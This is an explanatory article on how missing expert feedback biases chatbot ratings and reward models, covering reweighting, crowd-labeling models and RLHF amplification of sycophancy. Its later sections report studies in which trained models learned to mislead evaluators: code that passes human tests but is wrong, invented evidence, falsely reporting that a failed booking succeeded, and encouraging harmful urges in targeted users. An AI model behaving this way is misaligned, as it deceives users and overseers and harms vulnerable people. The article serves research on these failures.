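A company that wants expert judgements may not be able to identify experts by asking people whether they are experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69.0% of the time. Locally recruited students with English-language expertise scored 80.8%.

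The paper's explanation is that the recruitment website hadn't made clear that expertise in English meant linguistics. The local students may also have tried harder. Either way, crowdworkers' self-reported expertise didn't predict who would do the task well, even though the local students had much better judgement.

Verified qualifications should identify expertise better than a ticked box, but they are often too broad. A medical licence doesn't show that a physician knows the drug in question, and in Krichevsky and colleagues' study, the physician with four years' experience reported fewer errors than the one who had just started. Some useful expertise has no qualification, such as the Indonesian readers' knowledge of what jasmine suggests. A more direct measure is to plant errors in answers on a given subject, as researchers have done with code suggestions, and count how many each rater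 catches.

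## How missing expert feedback biases averages, and when reweighting repairs them

A company may judge its chatbot's answers by their approval rate, the share of ratings that are positive. This rate can be misleading because the people who rate answers differ from those who don't, and because raters may have missed errors. Reweighting, which means counting some responses more than others, can often correct for who responds, but it can't account for errors that nobody noticed.

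### Missing at random and missing not at random

Ratings are missing at random if, among conversations that look alike in the company's records, the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on what the rating would have been. Suppose pharmacists rate one answer in a hundred and patients one in twenty, whatever they think of the answer, and the company knows who the pharmacists are. The few ratings pharmacists give are a fair sample of those they would have given, so the company can give each one more weight.

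Ratings are missing not at random if, even after accounting for what is known about the user and the conversation, the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. A pharmacist might click thumbs-up when a chatbot gives the right dose of methotrexate but close the tab when the dose is wrong. Her recorded ratings are more favourable than her opinions, so giving them more weight would make the bias worse.

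Whether ratings are missing at random depends on the company's records as well as its users' behaviour. If pharmacists stay quiet regardless of the answer but the company can't tell them from patients, the ratings in its data are missing not at random. Pharmacists would have made a large share of the complaints, so a complaint is more likely to be missing than an approval, and no information in the records accounts for the difference.

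### Ten thousand answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 30% of them contain an error, so its true accuracy is 70%. Experts receive 2,000 of these answers and notice 80% of the errors. Other users receive the remaining 8,000 and notice 20%. Anyone who rates an answer gives it a thumbs-down if they noticed an error and a thumbs-up otherwise, and nobody mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one. Experts rate 1% of their answers and other users rate 5%. Real detection rates vary with the subject and the type of error, but fixed rates keep the arithmetic simple.

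| | Experts | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers received | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers with an error | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Errors noticed | 480 | 480 | 960 |
| Ratings given | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Complaints among those ratings (expected number) | 4.8 | 24 | 28.8 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 94% | 93.1% |

If the company knows which ratings came from experts, it can restore them to the 20% share of answers that experts receive:

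0.2 × 76% + 0.8 × 94% = 90.4%

The company would also get this approval rate if everyone rated every answer. It is still far above the true accuracy of 70%. The original approval rate was 23.1 points above the true accuracy, with 2.7 points due to opting out and 20.4 due to undetected errors.

Opting out skews measured approval here only because the groups notice different shares of errors. If both noticed 20%, both would approve of 94% of answers, and the average would be the same whoever responded. The effect is larger when experts make up more of the audience. If they received half of the answers, their low response rate would raise measured approval from 85% to 91%.

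Opting out does more damage to complaints, which a company uses to decide what to fix. If everyone rated 5% of their answers, the company could expect 48 complaints, half of them from experts. If experts rate only 1%, the total falls by 40% to 28.8, and the experts' share falls to 17%. Many of the lost complaints would probably have been about errors that other users can't see. A manager who watched only the approval rate would see it rise by less than three points and might think that was good news.

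### From complaints to an error rate

A company that knows what share of errors a group notices can divide the group's complaint rate by that share to get the error rate. Experts complain about 24% of the answers they rate and notice 80% of errors, so the error rate is 24% ÷ 80% = 30%. Other users complain about 6% and notice 20%, which also gives 30%, so in principle the company could find the error rate without any expert ratings.

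The calculation is much less sensitive to mistakes in the detection rate for experts than for other users. If the company assumed that experts' detection rate was 75% when it was 80%, it would estimate an error rate of 32%. If it made the same five-point mistake for other users, assuming 15% instead of 20%, it would estimate 40%.

People also complain about answers that are correct. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening, allows for this:

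error rate = (complaint rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose that other users also complain about 5% of sound answers. Their complaint rate rises to 9.5%, and dividing that by 20% would suggest that almost half of all answers were wrong. The full formula gives 4.5% ÷ 15%, or 30% again. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, meaning that raters complain about bad answers barely more often than good ones.

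Researchers now use this formula to correct the verdicts of AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's detection and false-alarm rates from examples that people have labelled. A company would need similar examples to measure the same rates for its users.

The correction fails completely if there are no complaints to scale up. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check on its conversations caught roughly a fifth of the systematic problems that human reviewers found. If such a check flags 10% of conversations and raises no false alarms, dividing by a fifth gives a true rate of around 50%. But in one batch of 100 conversations the check flagged none, so the corrected estimate would also be zero, even though reviewers confirmed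 23 defects.

The formula also assumes that the detection rate is the same across all cases, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes. A better model can break that assumption. Suppose 12 in every 100 answers contain an obvious error, which other users notice half the time, and 18 contain a subtle one, which they never notice. They complain about six of these 30 errors, so their detection rate is 20%. A new version makes four obvious errors but still makes 18 subtle ones. Complaints fall to two in 100, and dividing by the old detection rate gives an error rate of 10%, when the true rate is 22%. The company would have to measure the detection rate again after each update.

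### Why more ratings don't help

A company with few expert ratings might hope to make up for them with millions of ratings from everyone else. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows why this doesn't work. If n people respond out of a population of N, then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

Here σ, the standard deviation, measures how much opinions vary in the population. The square root depends on the fraction of the population that responds. The correlation ρ measures how strongly responding is associated with a favourable opinion. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but ρ can be far from zero when people choose whether to respond.

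In the example of 10,000 answers, people who would approve respond 4.3% of the time and people who would complain respond 3% of the time. That small difference makes ρ about 0.02. The square-root term is 4.8 and σ is 0.29, and multiplying the three gives the 2.7-point error.

If the chatbot gave ten million answers and people responded at the same rates, the company would have 420,000 ratings. The usual margin of error would shrink from 2.4 points to less than 0.1, but the approval rate would still be 2.7 points above the 90.4% the company would get if everyone responded. A random sample of about 115 ratings would typically be just as close to 90.4%. Even a perfect random sample of these users would not reveal the chatbot's 70% accuracy.

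Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) had a rare chance to test the identity in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, because official records showed how many American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. They compared three online surveys with those records. One survey, which recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by mid-May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by 14 points. A panel run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios had only about 1,000 responses per wave but was 4.2 points off, and its margin of error included the official figure in ten of 11 waves.

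In a country of roughly 255 million adults, a correlation (ρ) of only about 0.01 was enough to produce the Facebook survey's 17-point error. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the survey's weekly estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

Both large surveys had reweighted their responses. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. They were less likely to have been vaccinated, which explains part of the survey's error. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race, and its weighted sample matched the country on both, but its estimate was still far too high. This suggests that vaccinated people were over-represented even among people of similar age, race and education. A company could have the same problem if it weighted its ratings by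 profession but the pharmacists who responded were those who had noticed the fewest errors.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by researchers behind the Facebook survey, argues that ρ doesn't isolate the effect of who responds. When researchers calculate ρ from the gap between a survey and an official record, it also includes every other source of error, such as people misreporting their vaccinations. Likewise, comparing the chatbot's 93.1% approval rate with its true 70% accuracy gives a ρ of about 0.11. Most of that comes from undetected errors, but someone could easily attribute it all to opting out.

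The reply also argues that a biased survey may still be useful for tracking trends. That is true if the bias stays constant, but in the vaccine surveys it grew over the spring. A chatbot's approval rate would have the same problem if experts were gradually leaving.

Other surveys show the same pattern. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses estimated vaccine uptake less accurately than one with 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), state-level estimates of support for Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election had errors within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Vermont, but more than ten standard deviations outside it in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

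### Weighting by the chance of responding

Inverse-propensity weighting weights each rating by one divided by the probability of receiving it. If an expert rates 1% of the answers she receives, each of her ratings represents 100 answers and gets a weight of 100, while a rating from a user who rates 5% gets a weight of 20. In the example, the experts' 4.8 complaints count as 480, and the other users' 24 also count as 480. That makes 960 complaints about 10,000 answers, and approval returns to 90.4%.

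Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, because 20 expert ratings now carry a fifth of the total weight. The margin of error grows from 2.4 points to about 4.2, which is more than the 2.7-point bias the weights remove. A company with 100 times as much data would have a margin of only 0.4 points, so the weights would be well worth using for a large chatbot.

The weights also have to be based on the right groups. Suppose the company records only the topic of each conversation, and all 10,000 answers are about drugs. Every rating then gets the same weight, and approval stays at 93.1%.

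The same method can correct the data that trains a reward model. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models that learn from actions such as copying an answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so the chance of feedback depends on the type of request. A user may also like an answer without copying it. Meta's project with hearts had a similar problem when it labelled every answer without a heart as 0.

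The researchers hid most of the ratings in three public datasets of answers to imitate copying, then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model predicted. On UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers scored by GPT-4, a model that treated every uncopied answer as bad explained 14.6% of the variation. Adding inverse-propensity weights raised this only to 14.8%. The weights made the model worse on another dataset and helped slightly on the third. Weighting helps little if many of the answers labelled bad are actually good.

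The paper's own method estimates, for each uncopied answer, the probability that the user liked it and the probability that a user who liked it would copy it. It explained 52.1% of the variation on UltraFeedback. The simulation favoured this method because the simulated users copied only answers that were truly good, as the method assumes. A patient who copies a mistaken daily dose of methotrexate into her notes breaks that assumption, and her action would count as approval in the training data.

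### Election polls on a games console

The best-known success of reweighting used a very unrepresentative sample. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled Xbox users during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential election. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people, 93% of them men and 65% aged 18 to 29. Before reweighting, the responses implied a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

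The researchers corrected the results with poststratification. This method divides a population into cells, estimates the average opinion in each, and weights every cell by its true size:

estimate = Σ (cell size × average in cell) ÷ Σ (cell size)

Restoring experts to 20% of the ratings was poststratification with two cells. The Xbox study used 176,256 cells, one for every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the 2008 election. Dividing people this finely makes it more plausible that those who responded in a cell resemble those who didn't. But the study averaged only about two respondents per cell, and far fewer for older women, so simple averages within cells would have been useless.

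Multilevel regression solves this problem by estimating how each characteristic affects voting across the whole sample. The estimate for a cell with few respondents can then draw on people who share some of its characteristics. For example, the estimate for older women in Ohio who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 also draws on other Ohioans, other older people and other Obama voters. The researchers took the cell sizes from exit polls at the previous election. The day before the vote, their national estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the result, and their state estimates were off by an average of 2.5 points.

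Using the same Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent shift in support between the candidates arose because Democrats and Republicans responded at different rates. A chatbot's approval rate can likewise change when experts respond less, even if no one's opinion does, as in the example of 10,000 answers.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) applied poststratification to votes on AI models. The study recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models, and weighted the results to census figures for age, ethnicity and politics. Age mattered most, with a model's rank within an age group differing from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 54. A site whose voters were mostly students could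 get a misleading ranking, and weighting its votes in this way would help to correct it.

The study's weights would not correct for missing experts, because they didn't account for knowledge of the subject. A census can give the number of people over 54, but not the number who would recognise a wrong dose of methotrexate. To correct for missing experts, a company would need to know how many answers on each subject went to people who could judge them, and users' professions are only a rough guide to that.

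The Xbox polls also had an advantage that chatbot ratings lack, because respondents knew how they intended to vote and the researchers only had to correct for who responded. When Petrova and colleagues asked participants which of two models was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Participants may have seen no difference in trustworthiness or had no way to judge it, and reweighting can't turn those ties into informed judgments.

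### Models that infer who is skilled

When a company doesn't know which raters are experts, it can try to infer this from the ratings. The best-known method is a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the model uses items labelled by several people to estimate the correct labels and each rater's pattern of mistakes together. The calculation usually starts from the majority's labels and measures how often each rater disagrees with them. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

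This can fail badly when skilled raters are in the minority. Suppose a pharmacist and four patients all rate the same 100 answers, 30 of which contain an error. The patients all notice the same six obvious errors, and the pharmacist notices those six and 18 more. Because the four patients agree perfectly, the model treats their labels as the truth. It estimates that the patients never make mistakes and that the pharmacist raises a false alarm on 18 of the 94 answers it classifies as sound. The company would therefore give her ratings less weight, even though the 18 errors are real.

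The outcome depends on whether the patients miss the same errors. If each noticed a different random fifth of the 30, they would usually flag answers that the pharmacist had also marked. With enough ratings, the model could then identify her as the best rater.

In *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019) looked for a method that would work when experts are heavily outnumbered. They observed that most existing methods strengthen the majority's answer. Their method relies on experts tending to agree with one another because they know the answer, while people who guess agree only by chance. It removes the raters who agree least with the rest, one at a time, to find a small group whose agreement is unlikely to be luck.

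One test used answers from 45 crowdworkers in Japan to 36 multiple-choice medical questions. A majority vote of all the workers was right on 67% of the questions, and a model that estimated the workers' skill and the questions' difficulty was right on 69%. A majority vote within the small group was right on 97%, better than any single worker. But on questions about English, restricting the vote to the small group lowered accuracy from 47% to 40%, although another version of the method, which relied on the two workers it ranked as most reliable, reached 73%.

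The theory behind this method assumes that non-experts guess at random. But users who miss an error in a chatbot's answer have all read the same fluent explanation, and they may agree with one another more consistently than specialists do. The group that agrees most could then be people who share a misconception. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) proves a related impossibility result. If raters share a belief unrelated to the truth, and the company has no items with known answers, there is always a stable outcome in which even informed raters report the shared belief. A pharmacist whose pay depended on agreeing with other raters might stop reporting the errors that only she could see.

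Raters' reliability is also harder to estimate when their expertise varies by subject. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers two groups of raters, each expert on one type of item and ignorant about the other. The Dawid–Skene model can do worse than a majority vote in this case, because it gives each rater a single level of reliability across both types. A company could estimate pharmacists' reliability separately for drugs and tax law, but it would need enough ratings from each person on each subject.

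Replacing some human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem of shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that judges may have similar training data, so several can repeat the same error. *AGORA* (2026) presents a more efficient way to combine judges of uneven reliability, but acknowledges that the result inherits any bias they all share.

These methods are also hard to use on ordinary feedback because they need several people to rate the same answer, and normally only one person sees a chatbot's reply. They therefore suit paid annotation and voting on fixed sets of answers much better than thumbs-up clicks.

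### A test on simulated chatbot feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested several corrections on the kind of feedback a chatbot company collects. They too used UltraFeedback, and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. They grouped the prompts by topic and dropped about half, which fitted no group, leaving 10,232 answers on 18 topics. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

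The researchers then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some answers. The chance of rating a good answer ranged from 2% to 12% by topic. Users were more likely to rate bad answers. How much more likely also varied by topic, and could reach ten times in the main test.

The plain average of the ratings put the share of good answers at 26.2%, 36 points below the true share. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate to 37.9%. Most of the error remained because, within each topic, unhappy users responded more often than happy ones, so the ratings were missing not at random.

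The most accurate method was a statistical model that included rough prior knowledge about how people respond. The researchers assumed that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, and allowed a wide range around both figures. The model estimated that 54.8% of answers were good, an error of 7.7 points. Four similar models without this prior knowledge had errors of 22 to 33 points.

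The researchers repeated the test with weaker and stronger biases. The table gives the error of three methods, in percentage points.

| Most that users favour rating bad answers over good ones | Plain average | Weighted by topic | Model with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to rate both | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times as likely | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times as likely | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
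| Up to 30 times as likely | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but its results put the lowest error at 2.5. When the response rate depended only on the topic, simple weighting was almost perfect, and the model with prior knowledge did worse than no correction because it was correcting for a bias that didn't exist. When response also depended on satisfaction, the model was clearly better, with errors of 4 to 13 points.

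The model needs outside knowledge because many explanations fit the same ratings. Suppose that 1,000 answers receive 30 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. These counts would arise if half of the answers were good and users rated 6% of both kinds. They would also arise if 75% were good and users rated 4% of the good answers and 12% of the bad ones, or if 25% were good and users rated 12% of the good answers and 4% of the bad ones. For each topic, the company would have to work out three unknown numbers, the share of good answers and the two response rates, from two counts.

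Real ratings are just as ambiguous. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of a large sample of thumbs ratings given to Claude in October 2024 were positive, but cautions that raters are self-selected. If unhappy users were 2.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied users, about 89% of users would actually be satisfied; if they were half as likely, about 61% would be.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can get the prior knowledge it needs from its own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But as they acknowledge, turning those counts into response rates requires guessing what share of answers are good. If thumbs-down are twice as common as thumbs-up and that share is between 30% and 70%, unhappy users could be anywhere from slightly less likely to respond than happy users to almost five times as likely. The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because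 the 7% figure was exactly the midpoint of the range from which it drew the response rates.

The model's estimate is still very uncertain, with a 95% range of 37.6% to 72.0% in the main test. In 50 repeats of that test with new simulated users, the range always contained the true value but was typically about 40 percentage points wide. A company could use such a range to see that its raw ratings were far too pessimistic, but not to tell whether an update had made answers slightly better.

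In the simulation, dissatisfied users respond more than others, which makes the chatbot look worse than it is. Experts who notice errors and leave without giving feedback have the opposite effect, making it look better. Applying the wrong correction could increase the bias. In the example of 10,000 answers, 93.1% of ratings were positive, but if everyone had responded, 90.4% would have been. If the company assumed that unhappy users were 2.5 times as likely to respond, it would adjust its estimate up to 97%.

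Both effects may occur in the same product. Patients annoyed by a long answer might readily click thumbs-down, while pharmacists who see a dangerous one say nothing. The two biases could cancel out in the average, but the pharmacists' complaints would still be missing. In the simulation, every rating matches the answer's true quality, so users never miss an error. With real users, a perfect version of this correction would recover only the approval they would have given if everyone had rated, including those who missed errors.

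### Groups that never respond

Every form of reweighting requires some responses from the people it is meant to represent. If experts in the example never rated anything, their weight would be one divided by zero. The company would have 400 ratings from other users, 94% of them positive. Experts might approve of none of the answers or all of them, so approval across both groups could be anywhere from 75.2% to 95.2%. More ratings from other users would make the 94% more precise but would hardly narrow that range. To narrow it substantially, the company would need evidence about the experts themselves, such as follow-up responses from some of those who didn't rate.

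A multilevel model would still produce a figure for the experts, using responses from groups that resemble them. If the closest group were pharmacy students, who notice fewer errors, the estimate of approval would be too high. A manager couldn't tell from the final figure that it rested on an assumption instead of data, so the company should also check how many people responded in each group.

Business contracts can exclude all of a group's feedback by design. If a profession uses Copilot only through Business accounts, GitHub has no corrections from that profession to weight more heavily. It can give more weight to corrections from similar programmers on personal plans, but it must assume that they work on similar code and notice similar errors.

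Experts who stop asking questions disappear from the target population as well as from the ratings. Suppose that pharmacists used to receive 2,000 of the chatbot's answers about drugs and now receive 200, while other users still receive 8,000. If the company weights its ratings to match current use, it will get an approval rate of 93.6%, which is correct for the people who still ask but gives almost no weight to those who left. The company could instead weight them to match its earlier mix of users, provided that the remaining pharmacists judge answers much as those who left would have. If those who left had noticed more errors, and left for that reason, the reweighted rate will still be too high.

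## What a model learns from feedback with few experts in it

Reward model training gives an expert's vote the same weight as anyone else's, so if too few voters are experts, the model can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Training the chatbot on those scores then makes it give the wrong answer more often.

### How many expert votes a correct answer needs

Suppose people compare two answers about methotrexate, a correct one with a weekly dose and a more fluent one with a dangerous daily dose. Experts prefer the correct answer 90% of the time, and other users prefer it 40% of the time. If experts cast a share w of the votes, the correct answer wins with probability

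p = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

This is more than half only if w is above 20%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

| Experts' share of votes | Correct answer's share of wins | Its lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 42.4% | −0.31 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 55% | +0.20 |

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, experts received 20% of the answers but gave only 4.8% of the ratings, so the correct answer lost. It would have tied with the other answer if experts had rated as often as everyone else.

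The share of expert votes needed for the correct answer to win depends heavily on the other users. If they prefer the correct answer 45% of the time, experts need only 11% of the votes, but if they prefer it 30% of the time, experts need a third. If they prefer it more than half the time, it wins without any experts. Nahar and colleagues' participants were on average more satisfied with correct answers than with false ones, so expert votes probably aren't needed for many correct answers to win. Losing those votes matters most when an error makes an answer more attractive to people who can't spot it.

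### What the votes leave out

The reward model in this example receives the question and the two answers, but no information about who voted. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. After training on their votes, the chatbot mentions the grant less. This helps most students slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college.

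Votes also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 95 patients think the answer with the daily dose is better by one point, while five pharmacists think it is worse by 50 points because it could kill someone. Averaged over all 100 people, it is 1.55 points worse. But it wins 95 of the 100 votes, so the reward model puts it 2.9 points ahead.

With more than two answers, the result also depends on what else people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of votes that each answer wins against the others. A correct answer can therefore rank first even if it loses the direct comparison with a wrong one. Suppose experts cast 15% of the votes, so the correct answer wins 47.5% of the time against the wrong one, and the third option is a refusal to answer. The correct answer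 beats the refusal 91% of the time, but the wrong one beats it only 84% of the time, because most experts would rather see a refusal than a lethal dose. Averaged over both opponents, the correct answer wins just over 69% of its votes and the wrong one just over 68%, so the correct answer ranks higher.

A real reward model also generalises between questions. It usually starts as a language model, which may already encode the right dose. If votes on easier questions have trained it to reward correct answers, it may score the weekly dose higher even though most voters on that question did not choose it. The 20% threshold is therefore a guide to what a model learns from votes on one pair of answers, and does not predict how a whole chatbot will behave.

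Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people disagree for reasons the data don't record. The method detected such a conflict in a dataset that combined votes on helpfulness with votes on harmlessness. But it doesn't show which side is right, and if pharmacists cast very few votes, the range may stay narrow.

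### Which person to ask

If a company knows what its raters are good at, it can send each question to someone qualified to answer it. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers who each knew a different part of a task. Each teacher chose between two attempts according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in quality multiplied by β, the teacher's expertise on that comparison. A teacher guesses when β is zero and nearly always picks the better attempt when β is large.

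The researchers used the teachers' choices to train software on two simple control problems. When a random teacher judged each comparison, the software averaged 396 points at balancing a pole on a cart and 259 at making a simulated figure walk. When the most expert teacher judged each comparison, the averages rose to 756 and 890. Each average comes from only five runs, and the walking result is more convincing because the pole-balancing scores varied so much between runs.

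The experiment shows how much a company might gain by matching questions to raters, but the researchers gave the software each teacher's exact level of expertise, which nobody knows for real people. The formula also makes non-experts more reliable than they are in the methotrexate example, because even a teacher with low expertise is right at least half the time.

### How training enlarges a small bias

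A reward gap of −0.31 corresponds to a 58–42 split in the votes, which seems mild. Its effect on the chatbot can be much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In this formula, β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. For two kinds of answer, the rule becomes

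new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × e^(β × its lead)

Suppose the chatbot recommends the daily dose 10% of the time before training. The table shows how often it would do so afterwards.

| Strength of training (β) | Experts cast 4.8% of votes | Experts cast 30% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 8% |
| 5 | 34% | 4% |
| 10 | 70% | 1.5% |

When a modest majority of the feedback favors the wrong answer, strong training produces a chatbot that gives that answer most of the time. The same training almost eliminates the error if enough experts give feedback. The chatbot's initial answers also matter, because training can't amplify a recommendation for a daily dose if the chatbot never makes one. Current models get many well-known facts right, so the risk is greater on questions where their answers still vary.

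The table treats all wrong answers as equally persuasive, but a chatbot can phrase an error in countless ways, and training favours whichever version scores highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an error so convincing that the reward model scores it above everything else. Someone who reads one random answer will almost never see it. If a company generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep such an answer about 10% of the time, and with 1,000 answers about 63% of the time. The reward model's judgements can therefore look good on average even though its rare mistakes often determine which answer is kept.

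Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several new responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. On the prompts where agreement had scored higher, the more responses they generated, the more often the one they kept agreed with the user's mistake. On the other prompts, where corrections had scored higher, generating more responses made agreement less common and the model more accurate.

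The study concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It didn't vary how many experts had voted, but it suggests one reason why ordinary users' ratings could be riskier than those of paid annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. For example, a patient who mistakenly believes that methotrexate is a daily drug may reward a chatbot for agreeing. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman making a similar point and calling the choice between having the prompt's writer or someone else judge the answers "important and understudied." A pharmacist who rates answers to her own questions would have the same conflict of interest, but fewer false beliefs about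 drugs for the chatbot to confirm.

### Models that learned to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training for approval could teach a model to mislead people. In two experiments, they trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then had people judge whether the results were correct. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

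The researchers trained two versions of the story model. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

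| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

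Later work casts serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the stories to a small fraction of their length. In about 86–88% of cases, the model no longer had enough text to work out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. When they gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

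Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with Chatbot Arena votes, and not the human evaluations. They also found that roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task had been shortened, but they did not retrain that model. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended their design, saying that many companies still have to shorten texts and that they had withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check long articles either.

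The flawed experiment is still informative as an extreme case of missing experts. Its reward model lacked the story, much as patients lack knowledge of drugs, and training against it produced persuasive arguments instead of correct ones. But the model being trained couldn't find the right answer either, whereas a current chatbot often has the relevant knowledge. The corrected experiment suggests that training can improve accuracy even with a reward model based on ordinary people's votes, when the model can work out the answer and the reward model has the evidence to check it.

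Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They had language models play the users, trained a small chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated this several times. In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give the chatbot low ratings when it admitted the error. It learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

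In another scenario, people told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as wanting to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then steered people away from booking.

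The researchers simulated all the study's users and designed some to reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how common that feedback is. Carroll, who worked on this study, also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, and accepts there that training on user feedback has caused misleading behaviour in real products.

Its result about targeting suggests a problem that more expert votes might not solve. If a chatbot can infer from a user's wording that she is a pharmacist, training could teach it to give pharmacists the correct dose and patients the answer patients prefer. The pharmacists would rate their answers highly, but those ratings would not cover the answers patients got. Williams and colleagues did not test this case. To rule out the problem, a company would need experts to judge answers written for other people.

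### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on thumbs ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data.

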